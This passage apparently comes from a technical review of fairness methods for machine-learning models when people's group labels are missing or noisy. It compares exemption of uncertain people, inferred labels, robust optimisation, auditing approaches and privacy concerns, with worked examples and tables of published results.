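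The figures are averages of five runs. Average precision, which rewards a model for ranking the true positives first, takes the place of accuracy.

| Group labels | Average precision | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fair training | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 52.8 ± 0.8 |
| All correct | 80.4 ± 1.1 | 18.3 ± 1.1 |
| 10% missing | 81.0 ± 0.9 | 21.8 ± 1.9 |
| 30% missing | 81.4 ± 1.2 | 28.0 ± 1.3 |
| 50% missing | 83.3 ± 0.7 | 36.7 ± 1.7 |
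| 10% wrong | 82.8 ± 0.7 | 28.3 ± 2.6 |
| 30% wrong | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 53.1 ± 0.9 |

Making 10% of the labels wrong widened the gap about as much as removing 30% of them.

Exempting a random 30% of people from the fairness constraint increased disparity by 9.7 points and average precision by only 1.0 point, which is within the noise. CGL and FairDSR instead select people whose group is hard to predict. These people affect disparity less than average, so exempting them should increase it less, but this experiment did not test that.

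The experiment also kept the penalty's weight fixed. Flipping a share r of the labels at random multiplies the covariance between features and group label by 1 − 2r. HSIC squares that covariance, so the penalty keeps 64% of its strength when 10% of the labels are wrong and only 16% when 30% are. Much of the damage may come from this weaker penalty, which a developer could offset with a larger weight. Average precision rises towards that of the model without fair training as the labels get worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

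We can use these numbers to estimate when guessing group labels is better than exempting people from the penalty. Suppose half of the labels are missing. Exempting those people gives a gap of 36.7 points. A group classifier that labels 80% of them correctly would make 10% of all labels wrong. If those errors are random, the gap would be 28.3 points, which is 8.4 points smaller than with exemption.

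A group classifier's errors are not random, so the advantage can vanish. On UTKFace with a tenth of the group labels, pseudo-labels were 77.7% accurate, yet MFD's gap was only 1.5 points smaller than with random labels for everyone. The pseudo-labels became useful when CGL accepted only some of them.

### How accurate does the group classifier need to be?

Yanchen Wang and Lisa Singh of Georgetown University varied the accuracy of the guesses directly in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*. They tested six methods, none of which relaxes the constraint for uncertain people. Two were adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient, and the other four were:

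- **Resampling** duplicates or drops training examples to balance the groups.
- **Reweighting** gives examples from under-represented groups more weight.
- **Disparate impact remover** changes feature values so that their distributions match across groups.
- **Threshold optimizer** sets a separate cut-off for each group after training.

The fairness measure is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's. The ratio is 1 when the two rates are equal, and values below 0.8 are commonly treated, as a rule of thumb, as evidence of discrimination. A lender who approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A has a ratio of 0.67.

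In COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, the researchers flipped true group labels to create eleven levels of label accuracy, from 0% to 100%. They spread the errors evenly or concentrated them in one group. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, while fairness improved as the group labels became more accurate. All six methods performed similarly at 70 to 80% label accuracy, and the threshold optimizer was fairest above 90%.

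It made little difference which group had more errors. But the errors were random within each group, so this test doesn't cover errors linked to the decisions.

The experiment on a third dataset used real group classifiers. The task was to predict the party of 736 politicians from their Twitter posts. Three neural networks guessed each politician's gender, and the best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 76.5%. All three were 15 to 30% more accurate for men.

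| Training on the politicians' posts | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.52 |
| Best method with inferred gender (exponentiated gradient) | 0.733 |
| Best method with true gender (threshold optimizer) | 0.939 |

Guessed labels therefore improved the ratio about half as much as true labels did, and it stayed below 0.8. These ratios were calculated on the fifth of the data held out for testing, about 147 politicians, so small differences between methods mean little.

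When inferred group labels were 75% accurate, all six methods still improved fairness on all three datasets, and balanced accuracy on the main task changed by no more than 2%. Wrong labels hurt the disparate impact remover least, and the threshold optimizer and resampling most. The Georgetown study recommends using inferred labels only when they are at least 75% accurate. Fairness changed in proportion to label accuracy across the three levels the researchers compared (70%, 75% and 80%), so 75% does not mark a sudden drop in fairness.

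These results look much better than *FairSplit*'s, where 30% wrong labels removed the whole benefit. The difference may be partly due to how the methods use the measured gap. With two equal groups and labels that are 75% accurate, random errors halve the measured gap, so limiting it to 2 points keeps the true gap to at most 4, given enough data. A penalty with a fixed weight has no such guarantee, because the errors shrink the penalty along with the measured gap. Using a limit may also explain why pseudo-group labels did so well on Adult, where exponentiated gradient cut the true parity gap to 0.9 points with a group classifier that was 85% accurate.

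## Is it safe to exempt people whose group is hard to predict?

A model that isn't given group labels can treat groups differently only through other features, such as occupation or address. Kenfack and colleagues built FairDSR on the hypothesis that such a model can easily discriminate against people whose group is predictable, but hardly at all against people whose group is uncertain. If this is right, leaving people whose group is uncertain out of the fairness penalty should do little harm.

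Part of this is a mathematical fact. Each decision moves the demographic parity gap in proportion to p(x) − π. If nobody's group probability is further than d from the group share π, no model that uses the same features can have a gap larger than

d/(2π(1 − π))

With two groups of equal size and d = 0.05, the limit is 10 points. But this limit applies when the groups are hard to tell apart across the whole population. Exemption applies to some people in a population where others are easy to classify, and the usual tests classify someone as uncertain when p(x) is near one half, even if π is far from it. A group classifier may also be uncertain because it learned from too few labels. The target classifier usually has more data, so it could learn differences between the groups that the group classifier missed.

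### Uncertainty and disparity in five datasets

Kenfack and colleagues trained a logistic regression without a fairness penalty on five datasets and compared the model's disparity with the mean entropy of the group predictions. New Adult is a 2018 version of the Adult dataset with 1.6 million people.

| Dataset | Group | Mean entropy | Group classifier's accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
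| Adult | Sex | 0.15 | 85% | 18 points |
| CelebA | Sex | 0.21 | 83% | 17 points |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.39 | 72% | 28 points |
| New Adult | Sex | 0.42 | 68% | 6 points |
| LSAC | Sex | 0.66 | 55% | 1.4 points |

They conclude that disparity is higher where the group is easier to predict. The correlation between uncertainty (measured as entropy) and disparity is −0.61, but with only five datasets, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. It also depends on a single dataset, LSAC, and weakens to −0.13 without it. COMPAS doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the largest disparity but only middling uncertainty.

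LSAC is weaker evidence than it looks. If its two groups were equal in size, a mean entropy of 0.66 would still allow a gap of up to 26 points, so something other than uncertainty must keep the actual gap at 1.4 points. Adult and New Adult make the best comparison because both concern income and sex. New Adult has much higher entropy, and its gap is a third as wide. But its data come from 2018 rather than 1994, and it has 10 features instead of 15, so changes in the labour market or the choice of features could explain the difference.

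The case for exemption depends on which people within a dataset the model treats unequally, and even a strong correlation across datasets would not show this.

### Models trained only on uncertain people

Kenfack and colleagues also compared people within one dataset, Adult. They used conformal prediction to split its training data into people whose group was certain (the prediction set contained exactly one group) and people whose group was uncertain (the set contained both groups or neither). They then trained random forests on each part without a fairness penalty.

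| Training data | ε | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | | 82% | 8.0 points |
| Certain people | 0.05 | 84% | 12.3 points |
| Certain people | 0.10 | 83% | 10.9 points |
| Certain people | 0.20 | 83% | 11.0 points |
| Uncertain people | 0.05 | 77% | 0.9 points |
| Uncertain people | 0.10 | 77% | 0.6 points |
| Uncertain people | 0.20 | 76% | 0.3 points |

At ε = 0.05, the model trained on people whose group was uncertain had a 93% smaller gap than the one trained on people whose group was certain, and its accuracy was 7 points lower. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate and have no gap. The models trained on people whose group was uncertain have close to the same accuracy and gap as that model, so they may be fair mainly because they rarely predict a high income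 for anyone.

The result was less dramatic with FairDSR (uncertain), the variant in which Kenfack and colleagues used entropy to select the uncertain people and logistic regression to make the decisions. Each cell gives accuracy and the demographic parity gap.

| Dataset | Everyone, no penalty | Uncertain people only, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1%, 17.1 | 82.5%, 10.6 |
| CelebA | 80.3%, 17.6 | 78.2%, 7.1 |
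| COMPAS | 68.1%, 28.5 | 67.1%, 27.2 |
| LSAC | 79.3%, 1.4 | 79.4%, 1.5 |

The gap narrowed on Adult and CelebA, but FairDSR's certain variant, which does use a fairness constraint, brought it below 1 point on both with accuracy at least as high. On COMPAS, the reduction of 1.3 points is about one standard error. If models could hardly discriminate against people of uncertain race, a model that had learned only from such people should not have a gap of 27 points. (The suspected copying error in the COMPAS results makes this less certain.)

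Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in the Shadows*, got a more favourable result with a similar method. They trained an ensemble of group classifiers on half of the training data and used it to find the people in the other half whose group was most ambiguous. They then trained an ordinary classifier on only those people. They tested the method on Adult and COMPAS, with race as the group, and on German Credit, which has 1,000 borrowers, with age as the group. In nearly all cases, the gaps were smaller than those of two standard fairness methods that were given everyone's true group, usually with some loss of accuracy.

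The two papers' results conflict on where the approach works. Barrainkua and colleagues found the best trade-offs on German Credit and COMPAS, where their group classifiers were right about 70% and 67% of the time, but not on Adult, where they were right at least 92% of the time. Kenfack and colleagues found the reverse for COMPAS and Adult. Differences in models, thresholds and choice of group may explain this. Kenfack and colleagues grouped the people in Adult by sex.

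Both experiments also shrink the training set. German Credit leaves 350 people to select from, and a classifier may treat the groups alike because it has learned little about who repays. Barrainkua and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller training set may reduce accuracy. Neither paper reports results for a model trained on a random sample of the same size, which would be a useful control. The models trained on people whose group is predicted with confidence are a partial substitute, and the wider gaps between groups in those models suggest that the choice of people matters.

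These experiments keep uncertain people and drop everyone else, then calculate the gap over the whole test set, so they do not measure the effect of exempting uncertain people. A direct test would exempt those people from the penalty, then use their true groups to check how the finished model treats them.

### Equal treatment can still leave a gap

Suppose the hypothesis is entirely correct, and the model approves uncertain people at the same rate b whichever group they belong to. Suppose too that the penalty works perfectly on the certain people, so that the model approves a share a of them in both groups. If u_A and u_B are the shares of each group's members who are uncertain, the overall gap is

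(b − a) · (u_A − u_B)

The gap in approval rates between the two groups disappears only if people whose group is hard to predict are approved at the same rate as everyone else, or if both groups have the same share of such people.

Neither is likely when one group is small. Take 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from minority A, and suppose 100 applicants have p(x) = 0.5. Fifty of these belong to A and make up a quarter of the minority, and the other 50 make up about 6% of the majority. If the lender approves 60% of applicants whose group is certain and 20% of the rest, the minority's approval rate is 50% and the majority's is 57.5%. A penalty computed only on applicants whose group is certain would show no gap, although the true gap is 7.5 points.

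The problem comes from the test of uncertainty, which exempts people with p(x) near 0.5, although the people with no influence on this gap are those with p(x) = 0.2. The best group-blind rule for approvals makes no adjustment for people with p(x) = π, and Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that the same holds when a model predicts a numerical outcome. Theory therefore supports exempting people near 0.2 in this example, but a confidence threshold just below 0.8 would treat them as certain to belong to the majority.

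### Members of small groups are uncertain more often

A calibrated group classifier needs much stronger evidence to place someone in a small group than in a large one. If the minority is 20% of the population and the confidence threshold is 0.8, a person gets the minority label only if their features are at least 16 times as common in the minority as in the majority. The majority label requires no evidence, because someone with uninformative features already has a probability of 0.8 of belonging to the majority.

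To see what this does to the two groups, suppose a single score summarises each person's features. The score is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is 2 in the minority and 0 in the majority.

| Result at a threshold of 0.8 | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 35% | 84% |
| Wrong label | 16% | 1% |
| Uncertain | 49% | 15% |

Half of the minority would be exempt from the penalty, compared with about one in seven members of the majority. Even if all the confident labels were correct, a 20-point difference in approval rates between people with confident labels and people with uncertain ones would leave a gap of about 7 points between the two groups.

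Kenfack and colleagues found in their own data that the group classifier was more confident about people from well-represented groups, and that the difference between groups could grow as they lowered the entropy limit. They considered the risk acceptable because enough members of the disadvantaged group still fell below the limit. On LSAC, they called representation consistent despite a 35% difference between the groups at the average entropy. If that means 35 percentage points, every 10-point difference in approval rates between people whose group is predicted confidently and people whose group is not would add 3.5 points to the gap in approval rates between the groups.

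People whose group is predicted confidently may be unrepresentative of that group even when there are many of them, as Chen and colleagues found with mortgage applicants. A penalty calculated from them may miss a disparity that affects the rest of the group, or correct one that does not.

The "certain" variant of FairDSR adds another risk because it removes people whose group is uncertain from the training data altogether. The target classifier then learns less about the group that loses more members, which could make its predictions for that group less accurate. Kenfack and colleagues warn developers to check that training leaves no group out.

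### Fair to the guessed groups but not to the real ones

Generali Lince and colleagues give an example in which predictions satisfy demographic parity exactly for the guessed groups but not for the true ones. The example has two groups of equal size, A and B, and one feature x between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome to predict.

| Range of x | Share of A | Share of B | p(x) for A | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
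| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 1 | A |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 0 | B |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | 1/3 | B |

People are spread evenly within each range. The most accurate predictions that treat the guessed groups alike add 0.3 to x for everyone labelled A and subtract 0.2 for everyone labelled B. Both guessed groups then have predictions spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. However, 40% of the people truly in A and 60% of those truly in B have a prediction below 0.55. If a lender approved everyone above 0.55, approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points between the true groups, but an audit based on the guessed groups would find no gap.

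All the mistaken guesses are in the top range, where the confidence is only 2/3. A method that relaxes the constraint for uncertain people would exempt this range, so the remaining labels would all be correct, but it would still not achieve parity. Suppose the lender approves half of the certain people in each group and everyone in the top range, whose outcomes are the highest. The lender then approves 60% of A and 70% of B. The gap is half as wide as before and now favours B, again because the share of uncertain people differs between the groups, at 20% in A and 40% in B.

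In a second example, a model is fair when it receives people's true groups. When it receives guesses instead, 25% of one group and 50% of the other have predictions above a certain value.

Generali Lince and colleagues call the general result folklore and say they could find no published proof. The result shows that fairness for guessed groups does not guarantee fairness for real ones, but it doesn't show how often enforcing the first fails to achieve the second in practice. On Adult, treating every guess as correct nearly eliminated the true parity gap. In Generali Lince and colleagues' own experiments on law school grades and local crime rates, the method that relied on guessed groups had a worse trade-off curve than their method, which uses the group probabilities directly. Soft labels would also have revealed the problem in the example, because counting everyone in the top range as one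 third of a member of A gives a measured gap of exactly 20 points.

### Checking the finished model

The most reliable check is a random test sample with true group labels, and nearly all the experiments on these methods relied on one. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may not have such a sample. The sample should include enough exempt people to examine them separately. If approval rates are near one half, an auditor needs about 770 exempt people from each group to measure the gap in approval rates between groups to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, or about 190 from each group for a margin of 10 points. The auditor can also use the labels to calculate what share of each group the method exempts.

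If true labels are scarce, it makes sense to collect more of them from people whose group is hard to predict, because the other people's groups are already nearly known. The auditor then has to weight the results so that the hard-to-predict people do not count too heavily in the overall gap. In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) provide an auditing algorithm with statistical guarantees for datasets in which only some people have group labels.

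Using inferred groups for everyone else is riskier. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) notes that disparity estimates based on inferred groups are often biased, especially for minority groups. Adding contextual features to the race predictions improved the estimates on home loan and voter data, but unbiased estimates still require a condition similar to calibration. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proposes correcting the measured gap for the group classifier's error rates. This works perfectly if the error rates are known exactly, but the corrected figure can mislead if the method's assumptions fail.

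Semi-supervised auditing can get more out of a small labelled sample. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a method called Infairness for a different kind of missing data, where everyone's group is known but most people's true outcomes are not. Within each group, the auditor fits a model that predicts the outcome from the classifier's score and other information, then uses its predictions for the people without a recorded outcome. The model must include the classifier's decision as an input so that the prediction errors average out to zero among people with a positive decision and among people with a negative one, even if the model is otherwise wrong.

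In an audit of a system that detects depression from hospital records, 872 patients had a confirmed label and 28,766 did not. The Infairness method reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps by at least 43.5% compared with using the labelled patients alone. In some simulations, an older method that relied on stronger assumptions gave precise but wrong estimates. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled people, and less than 40% with 1,000.

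The same method should work when group labels are missing, although Gao and Gronsbell do not test this. An auditor can fit a new group classifier on a random labelled sample, with the model's decision as one of the inputs. The errors in the group probabilities will then be unrelated to the decisions, so they will not bias the weighted estimate of the demographic parity gap. But unlabelled people add information only to the extent that their group is predictable, so the gain would be smallest for people whose group is uncertain, and these are the people an auditor most needs to examine.

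### Do missing labels change the recommended method?

An audit often has to recommend one of several fairness methods. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested whether missing group labels change that recommendation. It compared ordinary training with four fairness methods on American census survey data, hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels from the methods, and checked whether the audit still recommended the same one.

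The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, compared with 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed. With no labels, the rate rose to 60.2%, partly because some methods produced identical models under different names. Counting those models as one lowered the rate to 43.7%. Hiding more labels from smaller groups made little difference. With about a tenth of the labels left, the rate was 44.6%, compared with 42.2% when the labels were missing at random.

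The reruns also used different samples of people, while the comparisons with missing labels kept the sample fixed, so the two rates measure different kinds of noise. If exempting uncertain people changes which method performs best, a developer should still check how often a plain rerun also changes it.

Tomar hid the group labels only from the fairness methods and used the true labels to evaluate the models and choose between them, so these results don't mean that an auditor can do without labels. None of the methods relaxed the constraint for people whose group was uncertain.

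Tomar recommends that audits report nine items, including who is missing labels and why, how much results vary between reruns, and accuracy in the worst-served group alongside overall accuracy. Reporting both accuracies matters because a gap can close without anyone benefiting. For example, the threshold optimizer reduced the equalized odds gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-served combination.

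### When people choose whether to disclose their group

A test sample of people who volunteer their group membership is not a random sample. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, distinguishes three cases. Whether people disclose their group may be unrelated to anything else about them, which the paper describes as nearly impossible. It may depend on recorded features such as education, in which case an auditor can give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely disclose. Or it may depend on the group itself, in which case recorded features are not enough to correct for it.

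This does more damage if disclosure is also related to the decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If half of A's members and a fifth of B's disclose their group regardless of the lender's decision, the approval rates among volunteers are still 60% and 40%. The audit is less precise but not biased. The group classifier would still be less accurate, so the developer might exempt the wrong people. Now suppose that 60% of B's approved members disclose their group but only 30% of its refused members do. B's approval rate among volunteers is then 57%, so the 20-point gap appears to be only 3 points. Recruiting more volunteers with the same disclosure pattern would not correct this.

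LinkedIn's experience suggests that such bias is hard to remove. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. The company's researchers tried to correct for self-selection by modelling who responds. The corrected estimates had the right direction but not the right size, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.

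### The privacy objection

Inferring people's group with a classifier overrides the choice of those who kept it private. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge this objection and say that developers should use such inferences only to assess and reduce bias. LinkedIn's researchers warn that someone could still identify individuals from aggregate results, the organisation could reuse the data for other purposes, and users could lose trust. They add that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect.

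Exempting uncertain people does not answer the objection, because the group classifier still has to score everyone to find out who is uncertain. The people it labels are also those whose group it has probably guessed correctly. Kenfack and colleagues present the uncertain variant as more ethical because it trains without inferred labels, but it still has to predict everyone's group to select the training data. They also concede that an attacker might be able to reconstruct people's groups from the finished model.

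LinkedIn's system shows how far an organisation can limit the intrusion when it only wants to measure a gap. It never assigns a race to an individual. It calculates probabilities from surnames and locations when it needs them, caps those that are nearly certain, encrypts them immediately and deletes them after use. One team holds the demographic estimates and another holds the model's results, and only the totals are decrypted. The system also randomly changes some self-reported answers so nobody can be sure what a particular member said.

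Training is harder to protect in this way. CGL and FairDSR attach a group label to each confidently classified person, which LinkedIn's rules would forbid. Soft labels avoid assigning anyone to a definite group, but a probability of 0.97 reveals almost as much. Leaving out the labels does not fully solve the problem either. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that the best fair predictions for people of unknown group already depend on a hidden estimate of that group.

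A developer could respect people's choice not to state their group by not guessing it and leaving them out of the penalty. This is another form of exemption and carries the same risk. If members of one group decline to answer more often, and the model approves people who decline at a different rate from people who answer, the groups' overall approval rates will still differ even when the penalty has removed every difference among those who answered.

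## Should uncertainty tighten the constraint instead?

When a group label is doubtful, a developer could require the model to stay within the fairness limit whichever group the person belongs to, rather than leave the person out of the fairness penalty. This approach, called robust optimisation, trains the model against the worst case among the group assignments that fit what the developer knows.

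### Three uncertain people, counted three ways

Suppose a lender knows the groups of 20 applicants. It approves 7 of the 10 in group A and 6 of the 10 in group B. The groups of three more applicants are uncertain. The lender approves the first two, whose probabilities of belonging to A are 0.7 and 0.4, and refuses the third, whose probability is 0.3.

| How the three count | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
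|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10.0 points |
| Fractionally | 8.1 of 11.4 | 6.9 of 11.6 | 11.6 points |
| Worst assignment (A, A, B) | 9 of 12 | 6 of 11 | 20.5 points |

The gap ranges from 3.0 points in B's favour to 20.5 points in A's across the eight ways to assign the three people. If the limit is 15 points, the lender's decisions pass when the three are exempt or count fractionally, but fail under the worst assignment. Approving one more known member of B would lower the worst gap to 11.4 points. If the limit were 10, the lender could also approve the third uncertain applicant, lowering the worst gap to 6.9. That second approval would reduce accuracy if the applicant would not repay.

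If the group probabilities are right and independent, the worst assignment has a probability of about 20%. With 300 uncertain people, a constraint covering all assignments would guard against a worst case whose probability is practically zero. Practical methods therefore restrict the set of assignments, using what the developer knows about error rates or group shares.

### A constraint sized by the label error rate

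In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) first ask what a developer can guarantee by treating the group labels as correct. Suppose a tenth of group A's members have the wrong label, and an equal number of outsiders are wrongly labelled A. The labelled group and the true group then share nine tenths of their members. Even if the model approves all the outsiders and none of the missing members, the two groups' approval rates differ by only 10 points. A model that meets the limit for the labelled groups therefore exceeds it by at most 10 points for the true groups.

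Their first method turns this bound into a constraint. It uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which considers every population within a certain distance of the observed one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any event. If γ is the share of a group's members with the wrong label, the method solves

minimise the loss, subject to: the fairness limit holds for every population within distance γ of each labelled group

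The true group is one of those populations, so any model that meets the constraint is fair to the true groups. The guarantee requires the labels to preserve each group's share of the population. Random errors break this condition when groups differ in size. Suppose one of three groups makes up 5% of the population, and a tenth of all people get a wrong label, chosen at random from the other two groups. The small group's label then goes to 4.5% of the population correctly and 4.75% wrongly. More than half of the people with that label belong to other groups, so the true group can be much further from the labelled group than γ = 0.1 allows.

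The constraint can also be very strict. Suppose each group's approval rate may fall at most α below the overall rate. At least one labelled group is at or below the overall rate, and some version of that group within distance γ has an approval rate γ lower. If γ is larger than α, a model can satisfy the constraint only by approving everyone or by approving at most a share α of people.

### Robust soft assignments

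The second method from Wang and colleagues needs more information and is usually less strict. The developer uses a small dataset with both true and guessed groups to estimate how often each guessed label corresponds to each true group. Everyone then gets a fractional membership, as with ordinary soft labels, but the fractions may vary with the model's decision and the true outcome, as long as they average out to the estimated rates. The fairness limit must hold even for the worst set of fractions that meets this condition.

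Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants labelled A and 40 of 100 labelled B, and 80% of the labels in each group are correct. If mistakes are equally common among approved and refused applicants, the true approval rates are 56% for A and 44% for B, a gap of 12 points. But the 20 members of B labelled A could all have been refused, and the 20 members of A labelled B could all have been approved. The lender would then be approving 80% of A and 20% of B. If instead those members of B were all approved and those members of A all refused, the rates would be 40% for A and 60% for B. The same labels and decisions therefore allow any gap from 60 points in A's favour to 20 in B's.

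Kallus, Mao and Zhou computed this kind of range for auditors, and Wang and colleagues use it as a training constraint. A model that satisfies the constraint is fair to the true groups, provided the estimated rates are right. The guessed groups can be of a different kind from the true ones. For example, country of residence could stand in for the language someone speaks at home.

Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised algorithm comes close to the most accurate model that satisfies this constraint. But that algorithm has to solve a hard optimisation problem exactly at every step, and it returns a random mixture of models. Their experiments use a simpler algorithm, which has no such proof. It finds the worst fractions for the current model, adjusts the model slightly and repeats.

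### What the guarantees cost

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult dataset, with three racial groups, and on data from 30,000 credit card clients, with three education levels. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the group labels with random wrong ones. On Adult, each group's true positive rate could be at most 5 points below the overall rate. On the credit data, the allowed gap was 3 points and also applied to false positive rates.

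Each cell gives the error rate in percent, then the largest violation for the true groups in percentage points. A negative violation means the model stayed within the limit.

| Wrong labels | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2, 0.2 | 14.8, −4.8 | 20.6, −0.6 | 18.2, 0.0 |
| 20% | 20.0, −4.5 | 15.7, −4.8 | 20.9, −0.8 | 18.2, 0.4 |
| 30% | 21.6, −4.4 | 15.8, 0.2 | 21.2, −0.6 | 19.8, −2.5 |
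| 40% | 20.9, −1.9 | 18.8, −1.6 | 21.0, −1.7 | 21.3, −2.8 |
| 50% | 21.9, −3.0 | 21.8, 0.4 | 21.1, −1.5 | 21.1, −1.4 |

Both methods kept violations at or near zero. Four of the averages were slightly positive, but all four were within one standard error of zero. Treating the wrong labels as correct kept the error rate close to that of a model trained on true groups, but the true violations grew as the labels got worse.

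The loss of accuracy was large relative to the disparity. Without any constraint, the error rate on Adult was 14.5% and the violation was only 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6. With a fifth of the group labels wrong, DRO added 5.5 points of error to remove that violation, while soft assignments added 1.2. With true group labels, a model could meet the limit with 0.1 points of extra error.

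Many of these models had also become nearly useless. Predicting a low income for everyone on Adult satisfies the constraint with an error rate of about 24%, and predicting no defaults on the credit data satisfies it with about 22%. The DRO models have error rates close to these in nearly every row, as expected when the label error rate exceeds the slack. The exception is Adult with 10% wrong labels, where the error rate seems too low for a model that met the whole constraint. Training may not have found the worst case there.

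### Adding constraints with the bootstrap

If the group labels are correct but scarce, the uncertainty comes mostly from which people happen to have them. Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, address this with the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result would vary between samples. The developer draws S random subsamples, with replacement, from the people with group labels. The model must then meet the fairness limit ε on the full labelled sample and on every subsample:

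minimise the loss, subject to G(full sample) ≤ ε and G(subsample i) ≤ ε for i = 1, …, S

The limit doesn't change, but the extra constraints tighten training. A model that barely meets the limit on the full sample will probably exceed it on some of the subsamples, so the model has to leave a margin on the full sample. For example, the approval gap for the lender's 60 labelled good payers has a standard error of about 12 points. For a fixed model, the largest gap among five subsamples of the same size would typically be about 14 points above the gap in the full sample.

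Shah and colleagues derive the idea from a case in which they can prove a strict guarantee, where the features, the outcome and the group attribute all follow a joint normal distribution. The fairness limit then applies to the squared correlation between the predictions and the group. Let a describe how the predictions correlate with the features, and let b describe how the group does. The correlation to limit is a · b, but the developer has only an estimate b̂ that is probably within a distance τ of b. Requiring the limit to hold for every possible b amounts to

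|a · b̂| + τ‖a‖ ≤ √ε

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. With ε = 0.025, τ = 0.05 and ‖a‖ = 1, the highest correlation that the model may show on the labelled data falls from 0.16 to 0.11.

Sometimes this extra strictness doesn't reduce accuracy, which Shah and colleagues call "free fairness". This happens, for example, when the most accurate predictions are so weakly correlated with the group that they already meet the tighter limit. In one simulation designed to show the effect, the robust method lost almost no accuracy once about 350 people had labels, and it never broke the true limit in 1,000 trials. The bootstrap version broke the limit less often than the ordinary constraint did, and using more subsamples reduced violations further.

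On the Adult dataset, with sex recorded for only 100 people, the ordinary constraint could not bring the disparity below a certain level, however low the developer set the limit. With five subsamples, the disparity came close to the levels achievable with true labels for everyone. Shah, Shen and colleagues got a similar result in *Group Fairness with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* when they predicted crime rates in American communities after adding random noise to the racial composition figures. They show the loss of accuracy only as trade-off curves, and describe predictive power as remaining relatively high.

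The strict guarantee does not apply to these real datasets. The bootstrap also misses errors that every subsample shares, because it measures only the variation between samples. For example, a group classifier may place black applicants from rich areas in the wrong group, or a group may be under-represented because its members rarely disclose their membership.

### Putting the highest losses in the worst-off group

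Like Ghosal and Li, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, aim to improve the group where the model does worst. During training, their method, Worst-off DRO, looks for the assignment of unlabelled people to groups that makes the weighted group losses as high as possible, then trains the model to reduce those losses. It does not guess anyone's actual group. People with a recorded group keep it, and each group's total must match its estimated share of the population to within a tolerance.

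The paper gives an example with three people and two groups, whose shares are 60% and 40%. The first group currently matters more because it has the higher weight for its size. It must contain 1.8 people, which is 60% of three. The method assigns it the person with the highest loss and 0.8 of the person with the next highest, and assigns the rest to the second group. If the losses are 3, 2 and 1, the first group's average loss is 2.56, compared with 2 for all three people. Without the limit on shares, all three people would go to the first group, and the losses would no longer affect the assignment.

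If the true assignment is in the permitted set, the quantity that training minimises is at least as high as the true objective, so pushing it down also limits the true one. The set probably contains the true assignment if group labels are missing completely at random and the tolerance is wide enough. For K labelled people among N, a tolerance of δ + ε is enough with a probability of at least

1 − 2e^(−2Nε²) − 2e^(−2Kδ²)

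A lender with 100 labels among 1,000 applicants could set δ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, which gives a probability of at least 96%. But the group shares could then be off by 20 points in either direction. Most of the experiments used training batches of 128 examples, and the bound is much weaker for samples of that size.

Lokhande and colleagues recorded groups for 5% to 11% of the training examples. Each cell gives accuracy in a designated minority group, then overall accuracy, both averaged over three runs. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and this version of Adult exaggerates the link between group and income.

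| Dataset | Ordinary training | Labelled examples only | Worst-off DRO | All true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60%, 87% | 44%, 81% | 65%, 89% | 83%, 92% |
| Colored MNIST | 13%, 79% | 36%, 76% | 39%, 77% | 50%, 75% |
| Adult | 68%, 92% | 67%, 90% | 71%, 91% | 82%, 88% |
| CelebA | 45%, 95% | 40%, 95% | 49%, 95% | 80%, 94% |

Worst-off DRO lowered overall accuracy by at most 2 points compared with ordinary training, and on Waterbirds it raised accuracy. But in the minority group, it closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and training with true group labels, except on Colored MNIST. This is probably partly because it ignores what people's features reveal about their group. Lokhande and colleagues avoid predicting groups for privacy reasons, so the worst assignment can put a person in group B even if a classifier would give group A a probability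 near 1. Ghosal and Li's soft labels, which use group predictions, did much better in the worst group on Waterbirds and CelebA, though the training settings differed.

### Have researchers compared tightening with relaxing?

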